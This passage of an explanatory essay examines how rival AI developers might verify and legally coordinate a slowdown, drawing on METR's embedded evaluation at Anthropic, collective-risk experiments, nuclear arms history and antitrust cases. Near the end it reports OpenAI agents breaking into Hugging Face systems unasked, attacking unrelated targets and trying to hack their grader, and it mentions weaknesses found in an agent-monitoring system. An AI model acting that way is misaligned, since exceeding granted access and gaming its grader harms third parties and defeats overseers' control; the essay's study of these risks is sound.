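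| Large training runs | Logs of which chips worked together, and for how long | How much better the methods have become |
| Company records | Budgets, plans, test results, interviews with staff | Whatever nobody wrote down or mentioned |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that many of the ideal technical tools for such checks do not exist yet, and suggests that physical access could often replace them. But sending inspectors makes the problem Coe and Vaynman describe worse, because a data centre may hold customers' data, a company's unreleased models and government work in the same building as the chips the inspectors want to count. A tool like the sensor at the missile factory would be safer. For example, it might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing anything about the model.

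Even if each side could track every chip, it could miss advances in the others' models, because developers keep learning to do more with the same computation. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every year, a cap set today would, after three years, allow models that would have needed eight times as much computation when the cap began. Staff interviews or a whistleblower might reveal such progress, as Pasechnik revealed Biopreparat's weapons work.

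Outsiders also struggle to see how much a company uses its own models for research, which is how recursive self-improvement would begin. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, tried to measure this inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about what it showed overall.

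Anthropic and METR also disagreed about a threshold, Anthropic's early-warning level for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed that level. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier report's reliance on a staff survey, which it thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed it. Rivals who agreed to stop at such a threshold could disagree in good faith about whether one of them had passed it.

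### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators more access. Earlier evaluators depended mainly on what a company chose to give them. For a 2025 review of Anthropic, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable. ABC News reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

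METR's access had begun by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up any right to block publication but can still redact some information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

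Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting company Accenture. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that watches the company's AI agents and found several new weaknesses. That was much more limited than a continuing post inside the company. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators become one of five elements of a law on frontier AI.

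Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. These examiners and METR have similar access but very different powers. A bank examiner works for the government, has a legal right to see the bank's records, and can call on regulators who can order changes, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Legal powers don't guarantee action, though. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve.

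Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, too many personal ties to the companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Curi (2026) reports a different complaint in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that some evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with AI catastrophe.

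The charge about personal ties does not fit well with METR's published work. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The points about staff and authority are stronger, since six people cannot follow everything at a company with thousands of employees, and an evaluator whose access is voluntary has to consider what would happen after a very damaging report. The nuclear operators' inspectors, by contrast, had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

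Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money. METR is funded by donations, though it accepts access and free use of models from AI companies. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but did not exist yet. It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

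An evaluator trusted by all sides could in theory see everything inside a company and tell its rivals only whether it was complying, which would remove the conflict between inspection and security. Coe and Vaynman doubt that this would be easy. Each side has to believe that the monitor is impartial and that no rival has infiltrated it, as the CIA reportedly did with the inspectors in Iraq. An organization with staff inside several AI companies would be an obvious target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that spring. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes nothing sensitive was obtained but called both incidents near misses.

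A simple verdict on compliance also requires a limit precise enough to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to produce new evidence about the risks and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators, and rival companies could learn from one another's methods.

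How much a company will let evaluators publish seems to depend on what they are evaluating. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. But when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. Rivals in a pacing agreement would want to know how much AI was speeding up one another's research.

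## Does shared fear of disaster bring rivals to agree?

In theory, a large enough shared danger turns a race into a stag hunt, in which rivals can hold back without threatening one another. Researchers have tested this by giving groups of students real money that they could lose in a simulated disaster.

### Experiments with a shared loss

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. Students saw one another's payments but could not talk. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If the fund fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

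Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one when it was 50 percent and none when it was 10 percent. The failures at 10 percent made financial sense, because a student would keep €20 if the group split the cost equally but €36 on average if the group paid nothing. At 90 percent, paying nothing would leave each student only €4 on average, yet half the groups still failed.

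In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students in groups of ten and let them communicate. Before buying poker chips for the group, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution. Neither was binding. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid all ten members 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

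A fair share of 15 chips cost €6. If the other nine students bought theirs, a student who bought none saved €6 but gave up 75 cents in payments and lost €15, so each student was better off buying a fair share. Eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it.

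Cooperation collapsed when the students didn't know how many chips they needed to avoid the loss. In another 20 groups, a computerized wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had paid. These groups pledged more than 150 chips on average but bought fewer than 80, and all 20 suffered the loss. Between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip cut the risk by one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also got the usual 5 cents, but an expensive chip cost €1. The students were back in a prisoner's dilemma, because buying the chip lost the buyer money even though it was worth €2 to the group as a whole.

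Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the range to find where cooperation breaks down. Ten groups played each version.

| Possible threshold (chips) | Value to the buyer of the risk one chip removes | Groups that escaped the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
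| Exactly 150 | €15, for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the others had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

An expensive chip cost its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent payment. Theory therefore predicted that cooperation would fail once the range was wider than about 16 chips, and it did. (The results for 150 chips and for 100 to 200 match those of the 2012 paper and appear to be the same data, so they are not an independent confirmation.)

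The formula behind this prediction gives more reason for hope than the table, because it implies that a severe enough disaster could in principle make up for not knowing where it begins. Cooperation can be stable if the loss is at least 95 cents times the width of the range of possible thresholds. For a threshold between 100 and 200 chips, that would be a loss of €95 instead of €15. Even an uncertain threshold helps a little. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

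These games leave out much of what creates rivalry. The students played for the price of a few meals. No player could win a prize by letting the others down or had to fear what another player would do with an advantage. The students also believed the odds because the experimenters had set them. Governments and companies have to estimate the odds themselves, and they often disagree.

### What the missile crisis did for the test ban

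The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and ten months later they signed the treaty that moved their nuclear tests underground. The fright may not have produced the treaty, however, because the idea was much older. The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in May 1955, mainly for propaganda, according to the Arms Control Association. The National Security Archive (2003) notes that the United States suggested in 1959, 1961 and 1962 banning all but underground tests. Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963, more than six months after the crisis.

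The Nuclear Museum quotes Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission at the time, as saying that the crisis left Kennedy "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known". But it did not settle the argument over inspections, and talks on a complete ban failed again. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

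Fear that other countries would get nuclear weapons also moved the American and Soviet governments toward the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have such weapons in the 1970s. He worried most about China, and the Soviet Union about West Germany. Averell Harriman, who negotiated the treaty for Kennedy, thought Khrushchev wanted it partly to isolate China, with which he was quarrelling bitterly. The Cuban missile crisis probably made both leaders readier to accept a partial ban that had already been proposed. They responded more directly to the danger the crisis had revealed by agreeing in June 1963 to set up an emergency communications link between Washington and Moscow.

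### The ozone hole and the experts

The dates fit even less well for the ozone hole. Governments signed the Vienna Convention, a framework for protecting the ozone layer that required no cuts, in March 1985. British scientists published their discovery of the hole that May. When governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists were still disputing the hole's cause. Two weeks later, an expedition to Antarctica announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. The hole's influence is easier to see in the complete phase-out that governments agreed to in London in 1990, because by then they knew the hole's cause.

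The political scientist Peter Haas offered a different explanation for such agreements in *International Organization* in 1992. Officials who face an unfamiliar danger turn to what he called an epistemic community, a network of recognized experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, ways of judging evidence, and a preferred policy. If experts in several countries give the same diagnosis, their governments' positions can converge even when the governments do not trust each other. Haas applied the idea to ozone protection, where atmospheric scientists and their allies held posts in the American government and the UN Environment Programme.

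The experts' influence is hard to measure because governments choose whom to listen to. British and French officials had access to much of the same ozone research as the Americans but were slower to support cuts. DuPont changed its position mainly when it expected regulation.

Agreement among experts can help bring rival governments to negotiate without settling their disputes, as a meeting of scientists in Geneva in the summer of 1958 illustrates. According to the National Security Archive's account, experts from both sides of the Cold War agreed that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric nuclear tests down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain stopped too. But the experts had not settled who would staff the posts or who could order an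 inspection, and governments argued about this for years. New American data then suggested that the experts had been too optimistic about telling underground tests from earthquakes. This suggestion turned out to be wrong, but it gave opponents of a ban another argument.

### The hydrogen bomb debate of 1949

On 5 October 1949, weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, Lewis Strauss urged the other four members of the US Atomic Energy Commission to respond with an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb. This weapon, then called the Super, would use an atomic bomb to ignite a far larger explosion. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer.

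The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, and all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a determined attempt had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. The bomb could devastate hundreds of square miles, and adding more of a cheap fuel could make it larger almost without limit. Using it would kill civilians on a scale the advisers compared to genocide.

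Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb whatever the Soviet Union did, hoping the example would help limit war. The physicists Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed instead that the US president invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because a country could not be confident in its design without a test, which other countries could probably detect from outside. If someone broke the pledge, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

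None of the advisers proposed disarming. The same report recommended finding ways to make more nuclear material and speeding up work on battlefield atomic weapons. The advisers could accept giving up the Super partly because the United States already had a large atomic stockpile.

The first objection was that the Soviet Union might not hold back. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that a "government of atheists" would not give up a weapon for moral reasons and that American renunciation could easily leave the Soviet Union as its only owner. If the United States later changed its mind, the reversal might look like a threat in a tense moment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called a world in which only the Soviet Union had the bomb "intolerable".

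In *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, Senator Brien McMahon found it inconsistent to call the Super uniquely terrible and also say that atomic bombs could answer it. By his figures, destroying 1,000 square miles would take one Super or about 143 atomic bombs. He called the Fermi and Rabi proposal "a mere paper pledge" that abandoned the American demand for strict controls. He had also heard that a test would leave no traces that distant instruments could detect, although the blast itself would be hard to overlook. He saw little benefit in learning of a Soviet bomb if the United States was too far behind to catch up.

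On 31 January 1950 President Truman met for seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for advice. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when they nodded, he said there was no choice. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman promised to continue the work until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon less than a year later.

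### Why fear of the rival won

McGeorge Bundy, formerly Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Truman had chosen correctly between the options he was given. But nobody offered him a mutual ban on tests. The advisers had accepted strict secrecy, Fermi and Rabi did not press their idea for a ban, and officials drafted no study of it. The proposal also looked weak beside the elaborate international controls that Washington had demanded since 1946. Neither government ever raised the possibility of restraint with the other.

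The physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still caught up in time. If York was right, the lag that worried McMahon was tolerable, and a pledge backed by detection would have carried little military risk. Bundy accepted the technical argument but doubted that any president could have survived the political damage if the United States had held back alone and the Soviet Union had got the weapon first.

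The Soviet side gives less reason for regret. Bundy found no sign that Stalin's government had hesitated. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and exploited it. This is strong evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example, but weaker evidence against a mutual ban, because the ban would have released the United States as soon as the Soviet Union tested.

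Both sides of the American debate feared the hydrogen bomb, so a lack of fear can't explain the outcome. In the experiments, a student who bought a chip reduced everyone's risk, and a country that stopped making CFCs or testing in the atmosphere reduced the harm to everyone whatever its rivals did. But giving up the American hydrogen bomb would not have protected Americans from a Soviet one. The more terrible the weapon looked, the worse it seemed to let only the Soviets have it, so the advisers' strongest argument also helped their opponents.

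The scientists also lacked the shared diagnosis that Haas describes. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence campaigned for the hydrogen bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) finds that most of the leading participants had changed sides at least once. Oppenheimer and Conant had supported work on the hydrogen bomb until shortly before the debate, and Fermi opposed it but accepted that the United States would have to build it if the Soviet Union did. None of them could compare views with Soviet physicists, who were also working in secret.

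### OpenAI, Hugging Face and a resignation

In July 2026, a group of AI agents run by OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked them to. Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

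In his September essay, Amodei gave this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic and other companies, and he asked every frontier developer to act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own. A failure at one company would then become a warning to all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear plant owners.

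On 12 September, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay within nine hours of its publication. Earlier that month, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire public warning about AI's threat to humanity. ABC News reports that the executives agreed on a slower pace after that resignation.

Hassabis and Amodei had already said in January that they would favour a pause if everyone joined, so these events are unlikely to have created the wish to slow down. More plausibly, the incident and the resignation made it easier to express that wish together, much as the missile crisis gave new urgency to an old proposal. Political pressure was also a factor at the time. Berkowitz notes that the midterm elections were 51 days away, that members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and that the appeals may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on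 terms it did not choose.

Developers who are equally afraid of a disaster can also disagree about whether to slow down, because they may not expect it to help. In the experiments, buying enough chips always prevented the loss, but slowing AI development can help prevent a disaster only if researchers use the time well. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

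### Is the fear overstated or self-serving?

On 14 September, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and argued that an agent would have to work well on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The damage in July was small, which fits their view. But the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone trusting them with access, so gradual deployment is less reassuring. One incident can't show whether a more capable group of agents would cause a catastrophe. Amodei's 6 to 12 months is a forecast that depends on how quickly the agents improve and whether their defects persist.

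Other critics doubted the executives' motives. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Amodei acknowledged that critics had long accused Anthropic of hype and seeking rules that would favour it.

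Sacks's test is not decisive, because a company that refuses to slow down alone may be pretending to be afraid, or may be afraid but expect its rivals to keep going. Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of sincere fear. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision gives up or at least delays a great deal of money, although a company may have other reasons to postpone a sale. Sincere fear and self-interest can also coexist, as they did at DuPont, and an agreement can work when both are present.

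A harder problem is that AI developers fear two different things. An AI system that nobody controls could harm every country, so restraint by any leading developer would reduce the danger to all. A rival with a decisive advantage from AI endangers only those it might use that advantage against, as with the hydrogen bomb. Amodei expresses both fears in his essay, and the second limits his response to the first, since he would slow American companies by no more than their lead over China.

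Berkowitz reported that nobody in China was having a similar moment of alarm, but some Chinese scientists do share the diagnosis. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and other Chinese and Western experts proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That group is probably the closest thing in AI to Haas's epistemic community, but its members do not run the companies or governments that would have to agree.

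## When is an agreement to slow down illegal?

In the United States, rival companies can break the law by agreeing to slow down, even if they all fear a disaster. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main competition statute, has prohibited agreements "in restraint of trade" since 1890. The worst violations are crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years, and customers who lose money can sue for three times their loss.

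Courts are suspicious of agreements to slow down because they are an easy way for companies to make money. If every maker of a product cuts output, the price goes up. Agreeing to hold back improvements is similarly profitable. A company that improves its product takes customers from its rivals, so they have to spend money on improvements too. If they all agree not to, they save the money and nobody loses customers. Without the agreement they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and competition law is meant to keep them there because their customers get better products and lower prices. Developers who make a restraint agreement are trying to escape the same dilemma.

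### Condemned outright or weighed

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company that slows down alone doesn't violate it, and neither do several companies that each slow down for their own reasons. Courts have two main ways to judge an agreement.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without asking whether they did any good. Price-fixing is the best-known example. Limits on output usually get the same treatment, as *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same thing.

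A joint pause in AI development looks like a limit on output, and the exceptions to the per se rule may not help. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because teams can't run a league without agreeing on some things, but it still struck the limits down. AI developers can build models without agreeing on anything, so they would have a weaker claim to the exception.

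The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes when the model meets agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low. It is higher if each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that can order pauses, because one company's failed test then halts another's work. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk.

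The kind of agreement most likely to work is also the riskiest legally. Clear commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating all help hold an agreement together, but Felstead points out that they would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement exists and what its terms are.

### Carmakers that held back cleaner engines

In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing smog-reducing equipment. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public health problem, and they shared pollution patents with one another free of charge. But according to the government, they had also agreed that none would install a new device before the others.

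In 1964, for example, the carmakers told California they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved devices from outside suppliers, which under state law made controls compulsory for the 1966 models. The carmakers then found they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

The defendants settled later in 1969 without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution equipment and from exchanging confidential information about it. It also required them to license their existing patents free to anyone who asked, and restricted their joint statements to regulators about emission standards. Some critics, including the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, had wanted a trial, which would have made the evidence public. Because there was no trial, the case is evidence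 of what the government was willing to challenge, but not of how a court would have ruled.

The European Commission brought a similar case half a century later. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group sold diesel cars that cleaned their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. In technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. A bigger tank could allow cleaner exhaust but takes up space in the car. Because of the agreement, each company knew that the others would not try to do better than the law required.

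In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on limiting technical development, without any price fixing or dividing up of customers. The Commission reduced the fines partly because it was the first such case.

Supporters of an AI pause want to hold back technology that they think endangers the public, whereas both groups of carmakers held back technology that protected it. That is a large moral difference, but it may not make the pause legal.

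### Can safety justify less competition?

The most important American ruling on this question came in 1978, when the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society forbade its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Court didn't decide whether that prediction was true. It held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, and that rivals can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In a passage that Felstead quotes, the Court called the society's argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act.

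The Court also refused to make an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services. It said such exceptions would amount to repealing the statute, and that the engineers should take their argument to Congress. In 1986 it applied the same reasoning to dentists in Indiana who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurance companies, supposedly to protect patients from bad decisions about their care.

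Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies. But people who drive over a badly designed bridge haven't hired the engineer either, so AI developers would have to rely mainly on the scale of the danger. They might do better with the narrower defence that an agreement on safety tests could help competition if it made customers who distrust AI willing to buy it. That defence works for tests but is hard to extend to a general slowdown.

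European law makes more allowance for safety and the environment than the US Sherman Act, which has no exemption like the one in the EU's treaty. The treaty bans agreements that limit technical development, but allows those that meet four conditions: they improve products or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave enough competition in the market.

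The Commission applied these conditions in 1999 to an agreement organized by CECED, the European association of appliance makers. Companies with over 90 percent of the European market had agreed to stop making or importing washing machines in the four least efficient of seven energy classes. These machines made up about a tenth of sales. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition because it removed cheap models from the shops. But buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, depending on how often they used the machine and the price of electricity. The Commission also estimated that the benefit to society from reduced pollution was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. It allowed the agreement until the end of 2001.

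CECED's members agreed on a minimum and could still compete to make better machines, whereas the German carmakers in effect agreed on a maximum. AI companies could agree on a minimum by promising not to release a model that fails certain safety tests. A limit on how fast models improve would be a maximum. In his September essay, Amodei asked for both common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, according to ABC News. The safety standards would probably be much easier to defend, even in Europe. Regulators could also calculate a washing machine's savings from its electricity use, but they have no comparable figure for how much danger a six-month pause in AI would avoid.

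### Legal ways to cooperate

American companies that want to cooperate on safety have several options. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives frontier AI developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The options protect different things, and most do not cover a joint slowdown.

| Route | What it allows | Problem for a joint slowdown |
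|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Agreeing on tests and technical requirements through a fair process | A promise about when to develop or release models goes beyond a standard |
| Agency review letter | Learning whether the Justice Department would challenge a plan | Customers and state governments can still sue |
| Joint research law | Sharing research, with lower damages if a court finds a violation | Doesn't cover promises to stop other research |
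| Government-sponsored agreement | Cooperating under official supervision, with a defence against lawsuits | Existing statutes were written for other purposes |
| Petitioning | Jointly asking for a law | Doesn't cover slowing down together in the meantime |
| Exemption | Whatever Congress permits | Congress has to pass it |

Standards are the most familiar route. Even in the AdBlue case, the European Commission told the carmakers that they could standardize the filler neck and set common quality requirements for the fluid. But rivals can misuse standards. In 1980, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members to vote down approval of a competing plastic pipe, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that they could be liable.

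In a review letter, the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. In 2000, for example, it approved a plan by the electricity industry's research institute to share information about cyberattacks. General advice is scarcer, because in December 2024 the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law, withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead reports that the two agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and that several submissions asked them to protect joint work on AI safety.

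Congress passed the joint research law in 1984 because it feared that American companies were avoiding useful cooperation. Courts must judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason, and members who have notified the government are liable for single instead of triple damages. Under this law, frontier developers could jointly study how to control dangerous models. But a pause consists mainly of promises to stay out of research beyond the venture's own, and the law generally doesn't protect such promises unless they are needed to safeguard secrets the members have shared.

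The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, including emergency preparedness. Officials supervise the meetings, and participants get a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to help companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. Using it for an agreement to produce less of something would be unusual. Informal encouragement from officials doesn't provide that defence. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices could not defend themselves by showing that officials had known and approved.

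Companies can safely lobby together for a law. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not violated the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, even though they intended that harm. If Congress responded to such lobbying by ordering all frontier developers to stop at some level of capability, obeying the order would not be a conspiracy.

Congress can also exempt companies from antitrust law without ordering them to do anything. It did this narrowly in 2006 for companies developing drugs and vaccines against epidemics and biological attacks. They could meet under the health secretary's supervision, and the attorney general could temporarily exempt the resulting agreements.

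### The request for an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between AI companies or at least make them possible. He wrote that the government wouldn't have to take part, but it would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the passage. The essay didn't specify the waiver's legal form. The Justice Department can decline to prosecute, but it can't take away a customer's right to sue without a statute.

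The request appears to have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let the companies coordinate a slowdown. A moat, in business slang, is whatever protects a company from competitors. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

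Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned AI companies' sincerity because they were asking for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The two requests are compatible, since regulation could take years and an exemption might apply in the meantime. But officials would set the limits under regulation, whereas a broad exemption could let the companies set their own.

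Altman took a different position from Amodei. He welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin its safety work. He was clearly right about some of that work, since a company can let outside evaluators into its offices without any agreement with its rivals. The legality of joint work is less certain. An article in ProMarket argues that even a private alliance for sharing sensitive information and safety practices risks violating the Sherman Act. If OpenAI's plans included a shared limit on development speed, going ahead without an exemption would carry a serious legal risk.

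### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). The plaintiffs want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They allege a single violation of Section 1 and ask for triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

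The complaint described in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) relies on public statements and press reports, whereas price-fixing cases often rely on secret meetings or leaked emails. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the same-day replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. They also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

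Stan reports that the complaint also cites the request for a waiver as evidence against the companies. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait proves they meant to go ahead. If a court accepted this argument, other companies would have a reason not to ask in public whether a safety agreement is legal.

The plaintiffs object to private agreements between the companies. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Huamani reports that they would accept each company slowing down on its own, and would not object to the companies asking for regulation or even an exemption.

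The plaintiffs' theory of harm is unusual because nobody has raised a price. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a service that would be worth $30 a month by next year under competition, but only $26 under an agreement to slow down. On this theory the subscriber loses $4 a month, which a court would triple to $12. The slowdown might also reduce the subscriber's chance of dying in a catastrophe, but after National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, a court might refuse to count that benefit.

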